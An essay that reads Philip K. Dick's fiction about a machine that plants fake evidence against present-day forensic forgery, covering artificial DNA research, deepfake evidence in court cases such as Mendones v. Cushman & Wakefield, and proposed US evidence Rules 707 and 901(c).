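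Bertrand also gives haste as a likely reason for the borrowing. Dick's agents received the outline on 18 March 1964 and the finished manuscript on 12 May, and he was writing other books that spring. Bruce Gillespie noticed the effects in a 1967 review that PKD Otaku reprints. He thought the killing by robot "nicely described" but most of the novel forgettable, and he complained mainly that Dick never properly explains who Lantano is.

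The investigator in the novel is Webster Foote, the head of a private detective agency. Miller's Book Review's *Fake World* calls him "uniquely positioned to separate fact from fiction", and he does recognise that a machine fabricated the clues against Brose. He starts with an advantage over Ackers because the machine is a weapon left over from the war. A detective could have heard of such weapons, and anyone who knows they exist has reason to suspect a frame from the start.

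Being right does less good this time than when Beam exposes the M and the innocent man goes home. Foote's investigation leads him to Lantano's estate, where he joins a plot to assassinate Brose. Lantano privately admits to him that he had Lindblom killed to turn Joseph Adams, a government speechwriter and Lindblom's friend, against Brose. Foote stays in the plot even so, but Adams backs out once he realises who was behind his friend's death. Lantano has less need to fool the police than Ackers's enemies did, since he mainly wants to persuade Adams, and for a while he succeeds.

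Carl Freedman's essay *Towards a Theory of Paranoia* (1984) includes the novel's machine, disguised as a television set, among its examples of how Dick connects paranoia with commodities and conspiracy under capitalism. The critic Kucukalic notes that Freedman treats this paranoia as part of Dick's literary and philosophical outlook, not as a symptom. Freedman's reading suits the 1957 story at least as well, because its television secretly belongs to a rich man who has plans for other people. Beam starts to work out those plans by asking how much the television cost.

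## Dick's claim that anything can be faked, tested on DNA and deepfakes

In his note on the story for *The Golden Man* (1980), Dick named two themes that ran through his work, whether the universe is real and whether we are all human. The M fits the second only loosely, because it fakes evidence of a person rather than trying to pass for one. Dick generalized from this that "anything can be faked, or anyhow evidence pointing to any given thing". He saw "no theoretical upper limit" to such fakery, and thought the idea was healthy unless you took it too seriously.

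The words "or anyhow" sensibly weaken the claim, since Tirol only needed to fake the things Lantano would have left behind, not Lantano himself. But even the weaker claim could mean either that a forger can copy any single trace or that a forger can produce a whole body of consistent evidence. The second is much harder, because each item has to agree with all the others and with records the forger may never have seen.

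### Lesser fakes

The story has plenty of smaller fakes. Beam gets into the Ackers apartment with a pocket oscillator and a supply of "skeleton patterns", one of which is close enough to a real neural pattern to open the lock. Dick calls Garth's protest "sheer window-dressing". Lantano isn't as rich as he pretends, so his fruit is wax and many of his antiques are fakes. The peaches he offered Ackers on the night of the arrest were probably wax too, but Ackers was impressed enough to ask him if he knew the fine for possessing natural fruit.

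Each of these fakes only has to pass the test that somebody applies. The lock checks a signal, and a visitor looks at a peach and politely declines it. Dick says Lantano takes a calculated risk each time he offers the bowl, because one bite would give him away. So the examples support a limited version of the claim about single traces: a forger who knows the test can often beat it, though the fake might fail a different one.

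In *The Penultimate Truth*, Dick imagined a way round that limit. Brose's forger makes false ancient artifacts, which Brose plans to send back in time and bury so that someone can dig them up in the present. The critic Umberto Rossi uses these artifacts to distinguish forging an object from manufacturing authenticity. An ordinary forger makes a new pot look old, but Brose's artifacts would really have spent centuries in the ground. A laboratory could correctly measure how long they had been buried, and only the claim about who made them would be false.

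The M does something similar without time travel. The police themselves collect the traces it plants on the floor and window frame, and can account for every hair from then on. Their records would be accurate but still lead them to the wrong man.

### Artificial DNA

The M's blood only had to be type O. A forger today would need to match a DNA profile, but Frumkin and colleagues showed in *Authentication of Forensic DNA Samples* (*Forensic Science International: Genetics*, 2010) that anyone with basic equipment and know-how could do it. The forger can use PCR, a standard way of copying chosen stretches of DNA, or a newer method that copies nearly all the DNA in a tiny sample. Neither method requires building a person's genome from scratch, because a forensic profile covers only a small number of places in it.

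A forger can put the artificial DNA on a surface, as though somebody had touched it, or add it to real human tissue. Blood is convenient because red blood cells carry no DNA. The forger can take anybody's blood, remove the white cells and add DNA with the profile of the person being framed.

Frumkin and colleagues put these artificial samples through standard profiling and got full profiles with no anomalies. They then looked at methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags that living cells attach to their DNA. Natural DNA had tags at only some of the places they checked, and the artificial DNA had none. A test based on this difference correctly separated natural from artificial samples of blood, saliva and touched surfaces.

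Dan Frumkin told *The New York Times* that "you can just engineer a crime scene". He had founded Nucleix, the company behind the test, so he also had a remedy to sell. Scientific American's *Lab creates fake DNA evidence* compared this to a hacker who takes down servers to sell security. His commercial interest is a reason to discount the alarm a little, but not to doubt the chemistry.

A forger could not beat the test by adding tags everywhere, because some places in natural DNA should have none. The forger would have to reproduce the natural pattern, which is difficult but not impossible in principle. Dick's claim that any single trace can be faked therefore holds, as long as "can" means "could, with enough skill".

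But the test can't detect real DNA that someone has planted. They could drop Lantano's own hair by the lamp without making any artificial DNA, and the hair would pass because its DNA is natural. This is probably one reason artificial DNA has mattered so little in practice. Crime laboratories have not made the test routine, and Nucleix has since turned to cancer tests.

Dick never says where the M gets its supplies. At Olum it produces enough blood and hair to build a wall, which suggests that it manufactures them, but Tirol could also have paid one of Lantano's servants to take hair from a hairbrush.

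### From the planted voice to the deepfake

The M's recorded curse is the closest it comes to present-day forgery. The machine destroys the film in Rosenburg's video recorder, presumably because it can't fake the picture, and says the three-word curse for the hidden sound recorder. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone makes or alters with AI to show something that never happened. Deepfakes could have supplied both the picture and the voice.

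This comparison comes from neither Dick, who died long before deepfakes, nor a critic of the story. Writers who connect Dick with AI have preferred other works. Salon's *Philip K. Dick predicted ChatGPT and its grim ramifications* (2023) starts from *The Penultimate Truth*, in which Joseph Adams writes propaganda with a machine called a rhetorizor. The novel's president, Talbot Yancy, is nearer to a deepfake. Miller's Book Review describes him as a lifelike figurehead who delivers other men's speeches to the people in the shelters. Okapal (2023), in *Questions About Authenticity from Androids in the Age of ChatGPT*, turns to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and its test for telling androids from humans. Programmable Mutter's *The PKD Dystopia* is about politics. Unlike Yancy and the androids, who have to convince people looking straight at them, the M only has to leave evidence behind.

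The M was also expensive, and somebody had to get it to Rosenburg's building. Maura Grossman, a lawyer who works on legal technology, says in Unpublished's *When Evidence Can Be Deepfaked, How Do Courts Decide What's Real?* that forging a signature used to take talent, but anyone could now fake her voice in two minutes. Beam's reasoning from the price of the M would not help an investigator with a forgery that costs almost nothing.

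In another respect, a deepfake gives investigators more leads than the M's planted evidence did. A recording usually reaches a court through a person, and the judge can ask that person where it came from, whereas nobody has to vouch for a hair that the police find under a lamp.

### A robotic witness in California

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in the Superior Court of California, the claimants asked for judgment without a trial and submitted videos of a supposed witness. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* blames lawyers for the videos, but the claimants were representing themselves, as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports.

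Judge Victoria Kolakowski found the woman on the screen monotone and "generally robotic". The woman didn't pause where a speaker would, and her mouth didn't match her words. The judge could also compare her with another exhibit that, according to EDRM, appeared to show the same woman, Geri Haas, in a real conversation. EDRM says the suspect videos had a looping picture and no facial expressions.

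One video's metadata, the information a file carries about how a device made it, attributed it to an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's objection that Apple's own AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. The old phone could not have added AI effects by itself. Kolakowski ordered the claimants to explain themselves, threw out the case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November.

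These forgers failed at both of Dick's tasks. The face was unconvincing, and the file's supposed history made the fake even less believable. But the case is weak evidence about competent forgers, because courts only learn about the fakes that somebody catches.

A federal case in Texas is more worrying. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential informant who gave the government fabricated audiovisual material good enough to get a person indicted. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed and gave no reason on the docket. The truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and the people who write the evidence rules heard of it because a judge mentioned it in a survey. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.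 This is much closer to what happened to Lantano, except that investigators could eventually pursue the informant.

### Can anyone tell?

American evidence law leaves judges and juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) introduces an article on the assumption behind this arrangement, that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for it to work. Judging by the word "illusion" in the title, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier almost certainly reject that assumption.

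Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, likewise say in *Deepest Fakes*, a *George Washington Law Review* article, that laypeople cannot tell today's deepfakes from genuine media and that even experts have trouble. The research they cite dates from 2021 and 2022, but newer fakes are hardly easier to detect. Simon Lavallée, a digital forensics expert quoted in the same article as Grossman, says that specialists can still spot anomalies in AI images, but he expects that in a year they won't. IBTimes UK (2026), in *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence*, reports that OpenAI and Meta warned American judges about the problem in October 2026, though courts had reported few cases.

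A weakness of software detectors is that forgers can learn from them. Diamantis and colleagues explain this with generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces samples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each time the second program succeeds, the result helps to train the first. Researchers once noticed that deepfake faces blinked at the wrong rate, and soon afterwards the forgers' software had corrected the error.

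So the article recommends that courts prepare for "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which no one can distinguish from real recordings by examining the file alone. This is the strongest form of Dick's claim about single traces. If such fakes arrive, courts will be able to authenticate a video only by finding out whether the event happened, which is what the video was supposed to prove.

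### What a recording is worth

The philosopher Don Fallis, whose work Diamantis and colleagues discuss, argues that deepfakes make it more likely that a video of an event will exist even though the event never happened. This is close to describing the damage in terms of the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video would turn up in 20 per cent of cases where a certain kind of assault took place and in 0.1 per cent of cases where it did not. The ratio is 200 to one. If cheap software raises the second figure to 2 per cent, the ratio falls to ten to one, and a viewer who can't tell real videos from fakes has to discount both equally.

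One response is to rely on provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from and who has handled it. Keith Raymond Harris, another philosopher, argues that a video's value depends on its source as well as its content, so people can still trust footage from sources that have proved reliable. Diamantis and colleagues think this is a step in the right direction but helps less in a courtroom, where the source is often one of the parties and each side has a reason to lie.

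They are also sceptical of technical provenance. A camera can sign its files cryptographically to show that they came from that device. But in 2018 researchers altered footage on police body cameras, and a simpler trick is to play a deepfake on a screen and film it with a trusted camera, which would give the recording a genuine signature.

Diamantis and colleagues instead recommend that courts treat a video much as they treat testimony, as something a person has put forward and must defend. This approach is older than photography. People have always been able to lie in court, and most people are only slightly better than chance at spotting a liar. Courts cope, as far as they do, by letting the other side challenge the story and by giving jurors the surrounding facts.

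This seems right for most recordings. It also gives the best reason to doubt Dick's claim about whole bodies of evidence. A forger can make a perfect video of Lantano in the apartment, but somebody else's camera may show him at dinner, and the forger can't deal with that footage without knowing about the camera. Even the M's ten traces, which agreed perfectly, could not explain a television on a kitchen floor.

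But context protects people only if someone looks at it, and a careful forger will plan for it. Tirol framed Lantano, a rival with an obvious motive, so a jury that looked beyond the traces would have found more reason to suspect Lantano.

### Real recordings that people call fake

Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Lawyers call this the "deepfake defence", and they call the wider advantage to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In CrimeReads' *How AI Deepfakes Are Changing the Rules of Crime Fiction*, a crime novelist predicts that the rich will use it best, because they can hire people to manage their reputations.

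Judges have mostly resisted the argument that evidence deserves less weight because it could be a deepfake. In a 2024 New York case that Diamantis and colleagues cite, the respondent made this argument about videos, but the court gave them great weight because clear evidence showed they were reliable. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario court that accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims about police body-camera footage. The Council advises judges to look at the rest of the evidence rather than accept such a claim merely because deepfakes exist or dismiss it without consideration.

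American rule-makers have been trying to write something firmer. They have two drafts, which deal with different problems:

- **Rule 707** covers output that a party admits came from a machine, such as an AI diagnosis. If no expert witness presents it, it would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony.
- **Rule 901(c)** covers evidence that one side says is an AI fabrication and the other side says is real.

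Rule 707 has got further. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department voting against. Some critics feared that the rule would cover ordinary surveillance footage and location data, and others feared that it would require experts whom poorer litigants couldn't afford. The advisory committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now and promised more study of both the rule and deepfakes.

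Interior's punch-card file is the sort of machine Rule 707 is meant to cover, since it takes in traces and outputs a name. The rule might not have helped Lantano much, because the file counted correctly and a judge at a hearing on its reliability could easily have praised its record.

The committee never published Rule 901(c) for comment. It kept the draft in reserve in 2025 so that it could act quickly if problems arose, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains. It arranged a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported around the start of November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, and neither draft is in force.

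The 2025 version of Rule 901(c) would require anyone who alleges a fabrication to produce some evidence of it first. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. This is a reasonable defence against the liar's dividend, because a defendant could not have a real recording thrown out just by calling it a deepfake. But the better the forgery, the less evidence its victim will have. Lantano says at once, correctly, that Tirol has framed him, but he has no evidence. In the bar that night, Beam tells Garth that he and Lantano both know it is a frame and that neither can prove it without an airtight alibi.
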